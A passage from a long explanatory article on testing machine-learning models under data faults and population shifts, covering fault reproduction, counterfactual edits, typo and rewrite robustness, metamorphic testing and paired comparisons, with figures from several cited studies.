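Some old rows may already have gaps, and these count towards the rate. If 10% of ages were missing before and 40% are now, the procedure should blank (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or one-third, of the remaining ages. To imitate a failed join, it should blank the affected columns in the same rows rather than separately, because a model that works well without a subscriber's age when it has her country may do badly when both are missing.

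Delays vary by weekday and time of day. When a weekly refresh fails, the summary gets a day older each day until the next one succeeds, so the procedure draws the summary's age from new rows for the same weekday. It matches lag in event processing by time of day because queues build up at busy hours. Both methods need old summaries or event logs with timestamps.

The recipes for translations and program versions estimate the changed program's behaviour from pairs of source values and results in the new batch, so they don't need the program itself. This is useful when another department owns the program, but the recipes can't estimate how it handles a payment code that doesn't appear in the new batch.

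### How close the estimates came

Leest and colleagues tested the method on real data with real differences between the old and new populations, and added faults to it. Part of the data came from TableShift, a set of 15 yes/no prediction tasks that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Each task has a natural dividing line, such as the region where a voter lives or how a patient was admitted to hospital. Leest and colleagues used the twelve tasks that are publicly available and varied the share of each batch that came from the far side of the line. At the smallest difference, those cases made up 40% of the old batch and 60% of the new one. At the largest, they made up none of the old batch and all of the new one.

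They also used three time-ordered datasets, covering KKBOX music subscriptions, New York taxi trips and LendingClub loans. They trained a linear model, a set of decision trees and a small neural network on each. The faults were quite severe. A single column lost half or all of its values, a group of columns went blank together in a quarter or half of the rows, listening summaries were not refreshed for one or two weeks, and taxi data arrived up to 10 or 20 minutes late.

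They compared the full method, which reproduces both the fault and the population change, with versions that reproduce only one of the two. They also compared it with ordinary weighting on all columns, Decker and colleagues' transport, and the assumption that nothing had changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1, in points out of 100.

| Estimate | TableShift, missing values | Churn, missing values | Churn, stale summaries | Loan default, missing values |
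|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.8 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| Weighting on all columns | 4.0 | 9.9 | 17.0 | 3.5 |
| Optimal transport | 12.2 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Population change only | 3.8 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Fault only | 4.0 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Both | 2.6 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 3.4 |

Across all the performance measures and types of fault, the full method had the lowest error in 27 of 30 comparisons. The gain was largest for the taxi data when the fault shifted or rescaled values. There, estimates of R², the share of the variation in trip times that the model explains, were off by 0.70 both when assuming no change and when using ordinary weighting. Reproducing the fault as well as the population change cut the error to 0.045.

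Simpler estimates were more accurate in the other three comparisons. For the F1 of the loan model, assuming no change was best when values were missing, and reproducing only the fault was best when a translation or program had changed. The loan model's F1 moved by only about three points, which left a more elaborate method little to estimate. On the churn data with stale summaries, ordinary weighting had a slightly smaller error, 6.4 points against 6.6, for AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer. For F1 in the same setting, weighting on the stale columns did much worse than assuming no change.

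Even the full method was off by nearly seven points of F1 on average for churn with missing values, so a team could easily mistake a modest decline for no decline. These conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew which fault they had introduced, supplied the matching recipe and had all the records it needed. They also mostly assigned faults at random, whereas a real join tends to fail for particular kinds of subscriber. The results show how well the method estimates performance after a correct diagnosis, but not how often a team would reach one in a system with long chains of dependent tables. Leest and colleagues didn't test what happens when the diagnosis is wrong.

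In a test with four faults active at once, the error fell with each additional fault the method reproduced. Once it reproduced at least one of the four, it beat ordinary weighting on every dataset and measure. A team can therefore start with the faults it already records.

A worked case follows the churn model through twelve weeks with five introduced faults. Outcomes arrive only after 37 days, because the model scores subscriptions a week before they expire and subscribers then have 30 days to renew. On average, the full estimate was closer to actual performance than ordinary weighting, but it was too low in week 4 and missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. That fall was already present in the original KKBOX data and wasn't caused by the introduced faults. The churn rate had nearly doubled from the week before, for reasons Leest and colleagues couldn't establish.

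The change may have been a concept shift, which no weighting based on the recorded inputs could have revealed. TableShift suggests that such weighting has this weakness in general. Gardner and colleagues found that models lost the most accuracy where the share of each outcome had changed most, and they think nearly all real shifts mix covariate, label and concept shift.

### What a repair would gain

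A team with five alerts has to decide which fault to repair first. Leest and colleagues define the repair gain of a fault as the model's performance with that fault repaired, minus its performance now. Both figures are for the current population and with all the other faults still in place. In their notation, where G stands for the population, M for the state of the recording process and the subscripts R and E for the reference data and the new batch,

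τⱼ = V(G_E, M_E[j ← R]) − V(G_E, M_E).

V is performance, and j ← R means that operation j works again as it did in the reference data. To estimate the gain, the tester makes two altered copies of each old case, one with all the current faults and one with all except j's, and applies the same weights to both.

The other faults have to stay because they can change how much a repair helps. Restoring ages may help very little while the country column is intact, but a good deal while it is blank. The gain also depends on the population. If a fault makes the model less accurate only for light listeners, the number of light listeners affects how much the repair helps.

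Leest and colleagues could measure the true gain because they had the new batch both with and without each fault. Adding the population weights lowered the average error in every combination of dataset, fault type and measure. For churn with missing values, the error in the estimated F1 gain was 3.3 points assuming that repairs achieve nothing, 2.4 when the estimate accounted for the fault alone, and 1.6 when it also accounted for the population change. On TableShift the weights helped less, cutting the error from 0.75 to 0.68 points, and the errors grew as the two populations moved further apart. Including the new outcomes in the weights reduced the errors further for F1 and accuracy. A team can do that only in hindsight, but the improvement confirms that the intact input columns had missed part of the population change.

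In the twelve-week churn case, the estimates would have changed what a sensible team did. In week 6 the profile join was failing for a substantial share of subscribers. That would normally be the alarming alert, but repairing the join offered little. Correcting the payment translation had the largest estimated and measured gains. By week 9 a program update had changed the currency units in the billing columns, and fixing the units was by far the most valuable repair. The full method ranked it first, though it underestimated the benefit. Without the population weights, the same repair appeared to do slight harm.

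In week 12, correcting the currency units was still the most useful repair. The listening summaries had grown steadily staler, but refreshing them would have lowered F1. The model would have been right more often about the subscribers it flagged but would have found fewer of those who left, and the second effect was larger. A service that mainly wants to avoid sending retention offers to loyal subscribers might still refresh the summaries.

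## Making the altered copy

The streaming service could reproduce each fault in its old rows because it knew what the fault did to every column. The effects of a change in people's circumstances are rarely known so fully, and a careless edit can describe a customer who wouldn't exist. Suppose the service plans to move its free subscribers to a paid plan without adverts and wants to know how its model will score them. If it changes only the plan column, the copies describe people who have lost the adverts but still listen as little as before. The standard account of how to make more realistic edits comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect.

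### Keeping the same customer

Suppose that monthly listening depends on the plan like this:

activity = 20 + 5 × plan + u.

Here plan is 0 for a free subscriber and 1 for a paid one, and u stands for everything else that makes this person listen more or less than others. It averages zero. One subscriber has plan 0 and activity 23. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out Pearl's procedure in three steps:

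- Abduction: infer what is particular to this case from what the service recorded. Since 23 = 20 + 0 + u, her u is 3.
- Action: set her plan to 1 and leave the rest of the model alone.
- Prediction: recompute whatever depends on the plan, with the same u. Her activity becomes 20 + 5 + 3 = 28.

A new subscriber on the paid plan, about whom the service knows nothing else, would average 25. If the service wrote 25 into the copy, the copy would differ from the original by only 2, although the plan adds 5, because the original subscriber listens more than most and would continue to do so. If every copy got the average, the test would no longer include light and heavy listeners. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) states formally that without evidence about a particular case, the abduction step is empty and the procedure gives the effect of an intervention in general.

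The same distinction matters for models that generate video of a road. A model could show what would have happened if the car had braked by continuing the video from the seconds before the decision, but it might then add a cyclist who was never there. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) instead requires the model to predict the outcome in the world that actually occurred, where the other road users move as they did. The model has to use the rest of the recording as well to find out how they moved.

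Pearl's procedure also determines which columns to change. The original and the copy share their background conditions, and the change affects only what is downstream of it, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains. The subscriber's country stays the same, but a column such as "hours per week", which the service computes from her activity, has to change.

The answer depends on the equation, and the textbook warns that this includes how the unexplained part enters. Suppose the other influences multiply:

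activity = (20 + 5 × plan) × v, where v averages 1.

Then her v is 23/20 = 1.15, and on the paid plan she would listen for 25 × 1.15 = 28.75. Both equations give the same average for each plan, so a team that looks only at averages can't choose between them. The 5 also has to be the plan's own effect. If keen listeners are more likely to pay, the gap between paid and free subscribers will overstate that effect.

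The shop's owner can't write an equation for a support message. Its u would include the customer's problem, order and way of writing, and the prediction step would have to produce the words this customer would have typed on a phone. In practice, the choice of editing method takes the place of abduction, because the owner treats whatever the edit leaves unchanged as particular to the customer.

### What each way of editing holds fixed

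A rule-based edit changes only what the rule specifies. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) wrote six such rules for typing errors, including hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two letters and leaving out a space. The rules never change numbers, because changing 2 pads of paper to 3 would change the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers edit only the question and reattach the options unchanged. Storing the random seed lets anyone repeat the test with the same errors. The shop would want to protect order numbers in the same way as the rules protect numbers here.

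A rule for altering inputs has to reflect how the people it imitates write. Korean keyboards build syllable blocks from single letters called jamo, so a typo can turn one valid syllable into another or break a block into loose letters. A rule that swaps whole characters would produce neither error. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, therefore built their errors from keystrokes and checked that their five error types cover the large majority of real ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also derives typos from each language's keyboard layout. A rule can also leave inconsistencies its author didn't foresee. If it replaces "Maria" with "Mark" throughout a complaint, the signature may still contain Maria's e-mail address.

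Re-running the data pipeline handles consequences better. The tester changes one step, and the software recomputes everything after it from the stored source data. Abduction takes almost no extra work here, because the events and codes on file already contain what is particular to the case. Suppose a column counts the taxi trips completed in the hour before a prediction at noon, and the test imitates a ten-minute delay. The copy should count trips from 11:00 to 11:50. Recomputing the column as though the time were 11:50 would start the count at 10:50 and include trips that the live system would have left out. Leest and colleagues therefore cut off the latest events but keep the window anchored at the time of the prediction. The method doesn't work for the owner's app, because the customer's wording changes before any of the shop's software runs.

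A language model can shorten thousands of messages, but it may also change other things about them. Hu and colleagues had a small model rewrite written questions as speech, then rewrite that speech the way a dictation tool might tidy it. A language model then judged whether each version was still the same question. The researchers gave the questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using six sets of problems in arithmetic, programming and general knowledge. The losses below are relative to accuracy on the original wording.

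| Rewriting | Still the same question | Accuracy lost, all questions | Accuracy lost, same question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a prepared talk | 94% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| As casual speech | 89% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Speech with tighter wording, in the same order | 83% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Speech compressed into textbook form | 73% | 24.1% | 14.9% |

Compression is similar to the change the owner has in mind, and more than a third of its apparent harm disappears once the questions whose meaning changed are removed. Some of these questions probably remain, since the judge was the same small model that did most of the rewriting. Hu and colleagues read 20 arithmetic problems that the judge had passed and that one model had solved in written form but failed as casual speech. The rewriting had changed the meaning of three of them.

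Other side effects leave the meaning intact. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied reward models, which score replies so that developers can train language models on the scores. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews with one attribute changed and found that it nearly always corrected the typos too. To see what this does to a test, they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. The rewritten version began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, so the opening vowel appeared to cost two points. They then had the model rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. This third version also scored −5.6, and comparing it with the second shows, correctly, that the first letter doesn't matter:

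effect = R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite),

where R is the score. Producing both versions of 25,000 reviews cost about $60. The estimate is right on average if the model's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewriting and if they add the same amount to the score whatever the attribute is.

The first condition is doubtful for the owner's test, because a model that lengthens a short message has to invent details to replace those the shortening removed. The comparison also leaves out the customer's original message. But the twice-rewritten version is still useful as a warning, because if the classifier treats it very differently from the original, the rewriting itself is affecting the results.

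Image generators can follow Pearl's steps literally. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) writes an image as x = g(ε, pa), where pa is the set of attributes that helped cause the image and ε is everything else about it. The software infers ε, changes one attribute to get pa*, and generates x* = g(ε, pa*). For the redrawn X-rays, pa would include the scanner, and ε would have to capture the patient's anatomy.

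General-purpose image editors work from a photograph and a written instruction, without an explicit account of what causes what in the scene. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) used them in *EDCT-Bench* to test whether models that answer questions about pictures rely on the evidence they cite. In one driving scene, the editor turned a red light green but didn't set the traffic moving, so a tester who wanted an ordinary green-light scene would also have to ask for that. Editors can also introduce unintended changes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows faces that an earlier method had edited to smile, many with glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin. If a classifier reacts to the glow, the result reflects a flaw in the editing rather than the smile.

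### How severe to make the change

When the shift has already happened, the severity of the alteration should match the new data, as it did for the streaming service's missing ages. The owner's app isn't out yet, so she has to guess how long requests will be or collect a few examples, perhaps by asking testers to send requests from an early version. If she guesses, she should use a range of lengths, since real customers won't all write eight words.

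Nobody can say in advance which level of corruption will do harm. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) reports that each data pipeline at Meta tolerates a different amount. A tester can therefore run several levels and see how the harm changes as corruption increases.

Hu and colleagues varied the share of words that contained typing errors. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words had an error, then fell. On school arithmetic, it dropped by 30 to 40 points when every word had one. A single test at 10% would have suggested that typos are harmless, and a single test at 100% would have shown a large drop on inputs that no customer sends. Lee and Lee altered 5% to 25% of the syllables in Korean exam questions, in five steps, and accuracy declined steadily from the start, by up to 10 points in the worst case. Deleting spaces had almost no effect even at the highest level. An error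 rate that hardly affects accuracy in one study therefore can't be assumed safe for another language or model.

A single number may also be a poor measure of severity. With 15.7% of the characters changed in both cases, replacing letters lowered the score by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%, because a reader can often guess a word with one wrong letter. How much alteration a model can tolerate also depends on how it works. Hu and colleagues ran one model with and without written reasoning before its answer. On 164 arithmetic problems, reasoning removed the 7.3-point loss from random wrong letters but increased the loss from compressed questions from 27.0 points to 33.5. They warn against applying their figures to the far stronger models behind commercial assistants,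 and note that people make different mistakes with their thumbs on a phone than on a full keyboard.

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) instead searches for the realistic pattern of errors that does the most damage, such as missing values confined to one group of people. This is a good way to find the worst case, but a team can't use it to predict the effect of a fault that occurs somewhere else.

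### Checking the copies

An altered copy should differ from its original only in the stated change and whatever follows from it. A program can check most of this for short edits. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), a language model accepts an edit only if it replaces one value in a sentence and preserves the structure around it. Changing 48 guests to 50 passes, but changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" fails because it adds information.

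For photographs, Ding and colleagues use software to outline the object that should change, then count the altered pixels inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside and less than 30% of those outside have changed. The background limit is lenient, since nearly a third of the background may change. Even so, on 128 edits the program's results matched one reviewer's judgments in 90% of cases and the other's in 95%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other in 87%.

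Numerical checks can miss what a person sees at once. The method that produced the glowing teeth scored slightly better than its rival on adding the intended attribute and on keeping the person recognisable. Somebody who knows the field should therefore look at a sample of copies. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators reviewed changes to the argument of scientific papers and judged 88% of them correct and 91% plausible. They disagreed about 40% of the edits to conclusions and a third of the edits to findings, partly because a word such as "significant" may or may not refer to a statistical test. Reviewers need written rules for cases like this.

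The people who answer the shop's messages should review the altered copies. They would notice that no customer writes "kindly process my refund" on a phone, or that a shortened message has lost the word that distinguishes a return from a repair. The owner could mix the copies with real short messages from her archive and ask the staff to pick out the fakes. The staff would need to check separately whether each copy still belongs in the same department as the original.

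Ding and colleagues retried each failed edit once, which fixed about a fifth of them, and dropped the rest. If the shop's rewriter fails mostly on long complaints about several problems, dropping those copies removes from the test the messages that shortening is most likely to spoil. The owner should report how many copies she dropped and what they were about.

### CHIVE, a worked case

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, edit real chat prompts to find out why a language model behaved oddly. Their system, CHIVE, draws mainly on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In one conversation, a user asked for an explanation of a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two inputs, named max and min. It picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number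 from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies.

CHIVE then renamed the inputs to a and b and left the rest of the code unchanged. With these names, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 replies. The error persisted with the names "upper" and "lower" but mostly disappeared with "multiplier" and "offset", so Gemma was apparently reading the names as a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

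The model's answer varies from run to run, so each version needs 30 replies to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Before any editing, a language model writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and another language model applies it to every reply to every version. The difference between two rates measured on 30 replies each has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so a fall of 83 points is far beyond chance, but a fall of 20 could be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if the rate moves by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it moves by at most 15, and they leave out the edits in between.

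They use only 10 replies per version when they produce training data, and so does *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which ran CHIVE on another 4,000 chat prompts with a newer model. This takes less compute but makes the estimated rates much noisier. If an edit truly lowers a rate from 65% to 35%, there is a 22% chance that two batches of ten will differ by no more than 10 points.

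An investigating agent, itself a language model, chooses the edits, usually 10 to 15 for each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues then remove unsuitable ones with three filters, all of which rely on language models:

- The explanation must name a concrete cause. A tendency to call a story's heroine Anna instead of Sarah after trivial changes to the prompt doesn't qualify.
- Another agent must get the same result when it makes the edit afresh from a short description. About 90% of the edits pass.
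- The edit must change one thing. A judge compares the two prompts without knowing what the edit did to the model's replies, describes the difference and flags any edit that alters several factors. About 90% pass here too.

The last filter matters most with long prompts, where the agent sometimes accidentally changed something else. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 testable claims about edits, and 1,294 of those claims remained in the final set. Much of that reduction came from the first filter and from balancing the numbers of effective and ineffective edits.

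The second filter is worth copying in a replay test, because a result that depends on one rewriter's habits is weak evidence about phone users. Hu and colleagues made a similar check by having two models tighten the same spoken questions. The two versions matched word for word only 4.5% of the time, yet the accuracy losses were close, at 7.0% and 8.1%.

CHIVE's results don't show how sensitive a model is in general, because Karvonen and colleagues keep only prompts on which the model did something unexpected in at least 30% of its replies, and the agent then searches for edits that make a difference. A team that wants to know how a shift will affect the model's behavior on its traffic needs a uniform sample of that traffic and one edit chosen in advance.

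An investigation with 30 replies per version costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating and judging models, or roughly $3,300 for a run of 4,714 prompts. Of the $1.90, finding promising prompts costs $0.20, the agent's experiments $0.96 and the final check $0.75. The check uses five judges, though Karvonen and colleagues think one would do. These figures leave out the cost of running the model under study, which they ran on their own machines. The version with 10 replies, fewer experiments and a single judge costs about $0.90. The owner already knows which edit she wants, so she would save most of the cost of the experiments but still have to pay for the rewriting and for somebody to check it.

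## Deciding what the model should answer

The owner now has a shortened copy of each of last spring's messages, and the classifier sends some copies to a different department than their originals. The change is an error if the copy still asks for the same refund, but it is correct if the shortening cut the sentence about the double charge and left only a question about the parcel. The owner should decide the right answer for each copy before she looks at the classifier's, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to accept almost any answer.

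She can expect one of three things of f(a(x)), the classifier's answer to the copy:

- The same answer, f(a(x)) = f(x). "Charged twice pls refund" belongs in billing, just as the longer version did.
- A move in a known direction. If the edit adds "and my parcel still hasn't come", the probability the classifier gives to deliveries should not fall.
- A different correct answer, f(a(x)) = y′. If the edit replaces "charged me twice" with "arrived broken", the message now belongs in returns.

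A tester who expects the model's answer to stay the same only needs to know that the edit doesn't matter. She needs to know which way the edit matters if she expects the answer to shift in a particular direction, and what the new answer should be if she expects a different one.

### Metamorphic testing and CheckList

Software testers had this problem long before language models, because for many programs nobody can say what the correct output is. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking related runs against each other instead. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route between two points, in a network too large to check directly, has length 34. If every road runs both ways, the shortest route back must also have length 34. The shortest distances from the start to any stop on the route and from that stop to the destination must add up to 34. If the program's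 answers fail either check, it has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know the true distance.

They also intended the method for live systems, which produce too many outputs to verify, and warned that reruns must not modify the production database. The shop should likewise make sure that a replayed refund request doesn't trigger a refund.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language models in CheckList, a method and software tool. CheckList combines simple hand-made examples with known answers, invariance tests, which require the answer to stay the same, and directional tests. The paper applied both kinds of test to tweets to airlines, without labels marking the tweets as positive or negative. In an invariance test, swapping one place name for another, such as Cuba for Canada, should not affect the sentiment, but it changed the prediction of Google's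 commercial service on 20.8% of tweets. In a directional test, adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but Google's score rose by more than the permitted 0.1 on 34.6% of tweets, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's.

A directional test in CheckList can also have a target answer. One task was to decide whether two questions are duplicates. If both ask about the population of England and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, the correct answer becomes "not duplicates".

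### Expecting the same answer

The same-answer test needs no known outcomes, so the owner could run it on yesterday's messages before the staff have closed any of the cases. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that a tester can state the expected relation once and then apply it to millions of inputs without paying anyone to label them.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured what this misses. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations, most of which expected the same answer. Their data came with correct answers to the originals, so they could compare the two kinds of check:

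| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 53% | 27% |
| Test failed | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the model's answers violated the relation in little more than a quarter of those. A model that misreads a question usually misreads the paraphrase too. If the shop's classifier sends every message about gift cards, and every shortened copy, to technical help, it passes all of those tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern in some weak models, which answered paraphrases very consistently but mostly wrongly. Among larger models, accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79.

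The test can also penalise an improvement. If the classifier misroutes a rambling complaint but routes the short version correctly, the owner would count the changed answer as a failure unless she knew where the complaint should have gone.

One remedy is to test only originals that the model answers correctly, as *CPU-ARC* (2026) does for software that reuses an AI agent's earlier reasoning. This excludes cases the model consistently gets wrong, but it also prevents the test from showing any improvement. Some originals will have been answered correctly only by chance, just as some past failures will have been wrong only by chance. The owner therefore needs to replay the unedited originals as a control to see how much of the drop in accuracy the edit caused.

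The tests also raise false alarms. Cho and colleagues read more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of the others was the edit itself. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about its "apitpul". Whether an edit should change the output also depends on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" shouldn't change which film a question is about, but it may rightly raise the score that a model gives a review for how positive it is.

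### Expecting a direction

In medicine, the tester often knows that a change makes the patient's outlook worse, but not what would have happened to the patient. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) used 1,001 real notes on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They removed everything that nobody could have known at admission, then made 166,731 altered copies by changing one thing at a time, either the patient's age, gender or ethnicity, or one of six vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure or temperature. They asked eight language models to predict from each note whether the patient would die in hospital and how long the intensive-care stay would last.

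Each vital sign was placed on a severity scale based on clinical guidelines. A heart rate of 51 to 90 is normal, 91 to 110 is high, and above 110 is very high. If an edit raises the heart rate from 89 to 120, the predicted risk of death and length of stay should both go up.

On the full notes, the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction for 67% of the altered copies, averaged over the models. Guessing would be right about half the time. On short versions with only the nine variables, the figure was 88%. For length of stay, the figures were 65% on the full notes and 81% on the short ones. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suspect that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of a single vital sign. Testing on the short notes therefore shows whether a model can use a heart rate, but the full notes are closer to what it would receive in a hospital. Averages over many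 patients followed the order of severity in more than 90% of checks, even on the full notes. A hospital that looked only at those averages would miss the many individual patients whose predicted risk moved the wrong way.

The expected direction is an assumption, and it is safer for predicting death than for predicting length of stay. A sicker patient may stay longer, or may die on the second day and so have a short stay. The severity scale also treats very low and very high values as equally serious. A directional test doesn't check the size of the change, so a model passes even if it raises the predicted risk of death by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

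### Expecting a different answer

A model that ignores its input can't pass a test in which the right answer changes with the input. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. Three clinicians wrote all the cases in the patient's or parent's voice, so these are not recorded inputs. The second case in each pair changes as few details as possible, such as a symptom, its severity or its timing, to make a different diagnosis correct.

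Their main measure is how often the model gets the changed case wrong when it got the original right.

| Model | Original right | Changed case wrong, when original right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their search method | 81.6% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

In the last row, the model has reference texts to consult. An ordinary search doesn't help much, because the two cases in a pair are so similar that it returns nearly the same passages for both. Adewuyi and colleagues therefore had the software search again for any detail of the case that the first passages hadn't covered.

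They describe the failure as fixation: the model keeps the old diagnosis although the facts have changed. But their measure counts any wrong diagnosis of the changed case, including one that matches neither case in the pair. An older model, GPT-4o with the same search method, got the changed case right in 107 of the 167 pairs where it got the original right, and in 32 of the 50 where it got the original wrong, which is 64% in both groups. Getting the original right did not make it more likely to fail the changed case, so the measure may mostly show how hard the changed cases are. Measuring fixation requires counting how often the wrong answer is the old diagnosis. The owner can do this easily by checking whether a message edited to be about a broken kettle still goes to billing.

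### When a patient's sex bears on the answer

Researchers often test for bias by swapping a patient's sex and expecting the same answer. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, did this with real emergency-department records, adding invented first names because the records had none. They expected each of five models to assign the same urgency to both versions, but every model changed it in at least 9.9% of pairs. They excluded obstetric cases from the start and did not make swapped copies of another 22 sex-linked cases, out of 9,368.

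Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used a list of keywords to screen out cases where the patient's sex matters. The list includes "pregnant" and "prostate" but also "period" and "ultrasound", so it probably removes some patients whose sex doesn't matter. It also can't catch every case where sex does matter.

Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, is one example. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, by Mills, Newby and colleagues, defines acute heart-muscle injury by a rise or fall in troponin with at least one value above a limit that differs by sex. For one troponin I test, *Macrotroponin Complexes and Risk of Cardiovascular Events* gives the limits as 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. Suppose a man with chest pain has a reading that rises to 25. This is below the limit for men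 but above the limit for women, so if the tester changes "he" to "she" and the model gives the same answer, one of the two answers is wrong. The filter would miss this case because no word in the record triggers it.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that a model that treats all groups alike could pass 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models. Their own benchmarks pair 1,000 questions where the groups should be treated differently with 1,000 where they shouldn't. A model has to do well on both halves, so it can't succeed by always or never differentiating. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often fail the first half because they follow the easy rule of treating everybody the same instead of working through the harder question. If so, a test that always expects the same answer for every group would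 reward that shortcut.

Wang and colleagues also separate questions about how the world is from questions about how it should be. In DeVisE, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients where the difference was significant. If Black patients at that hospital did stay longer, a model would be right to predict longer stays for them, but wrong to recommend different care on that basis. The tester has to decide which kind of question the model is answering before judging whether a difference is an error.

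### When the copy has lost something

Suppose the rewriter turns a long complaint about a kettle into "kettle not right, can you sort it". Nobody could tell from this whether the customer wants a return, a replacement for a late delivery or help with the switch, so the model should ask. If the owner still treats the original department as the correct answer, she will mark a sensible request for more detail as an error and a lucky guess as correct.

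In *RefusalBench* (2025), the expected answer depends on the strength of the edit. Mild edits leave a question answerable, while stronger ones remove or confuse enough information that a careful model should decline to answer. The owner needs people to decide which of her altered copies are still answerable, and *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for questions about videos, describes a suitable procedure. Three people who hadn't seen the correct answer first judged whether the altered version was still answerable, then answered it. They checked 200 copies for each type of edit. For every type, at least 98.5% were still answerable, and at least 99.5% of those kept the original answer.

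Her staff could do the same with a sample of the shortened messages. If most of them choose the same department, that is the expected answer, even if it differs from the original. If they can't tell, the classifier should ask the customer, or at least report low confidence if it can only choose among four departments.

She shouldn't automatically discard the copies that nobody could route. If real customers leave out the same details when writing on their phones, she can use the share of such messages to estimate how often the shop will have to write back. If a comparison with real short messages shows that the rewriter dropped details a customer would have kept, the copies are faulty and she should discard them.

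### Carrying over a known outcome

The streaming service's failed join affected only the records, so it was reasonable to reuse the outcome recorded in the reference data as the correct answer for the altered copy. This is much less safe when the edit changes the customer's circumstances. If 5% of the copies have a new correct answer and the owner keeps the old ones, a perfect classifier will appear wrong on 5% of them, and one that ignores the change will look better than it is.

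Gourabathina and colleagues show one way to check whether an alteration changes the right answer. They rewrote patients' messages to sound more emotional or less certain, and first scored the models' advice against the majority recommendation of three physicians for the original message. They also asked physicians about the rewritten versions, without showing anyone two versions of the same case. They then repeated the analysis on only the cases where the majority recommendation had stayed the same. The five models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over changes to tone and gender, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' stability partly results from selecting cases by their own answers, but the models' losses don't. Gourabathina and colleagues add that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation doesn't prove that two versions are clinically equivalent.

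This check is possible because the correct answer is a judgment that somebody can make again. The shop's staff can reconsider which department is correct, and they should do so for the originals too if refunds have moved from billing to returns since last spring. This doesn't work for events such as a death or a cancelled subscription. Nobody can look up whether a free subscriber who stayed last year would have stayed if she had had to pay. The service can at most expect the prediction to change in a certain direction. For instance, its model shouldn't rate her less likely to leave once her free plan is gone, though even that depends on how much she dislikes the adverts.

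## Comparing each altered copy with its original

Suppose the owner has drawn 1,000 of last spring's messages at random, shortened each one and settled the correct department for every copy. The classifier routes 900 of the originals correctly but only 870 of the copies, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. Because every copy has its own original, she can also sort the cases by both results:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
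|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

With two unrelated sets of messages, she would know only the totals.

### What pairing gains

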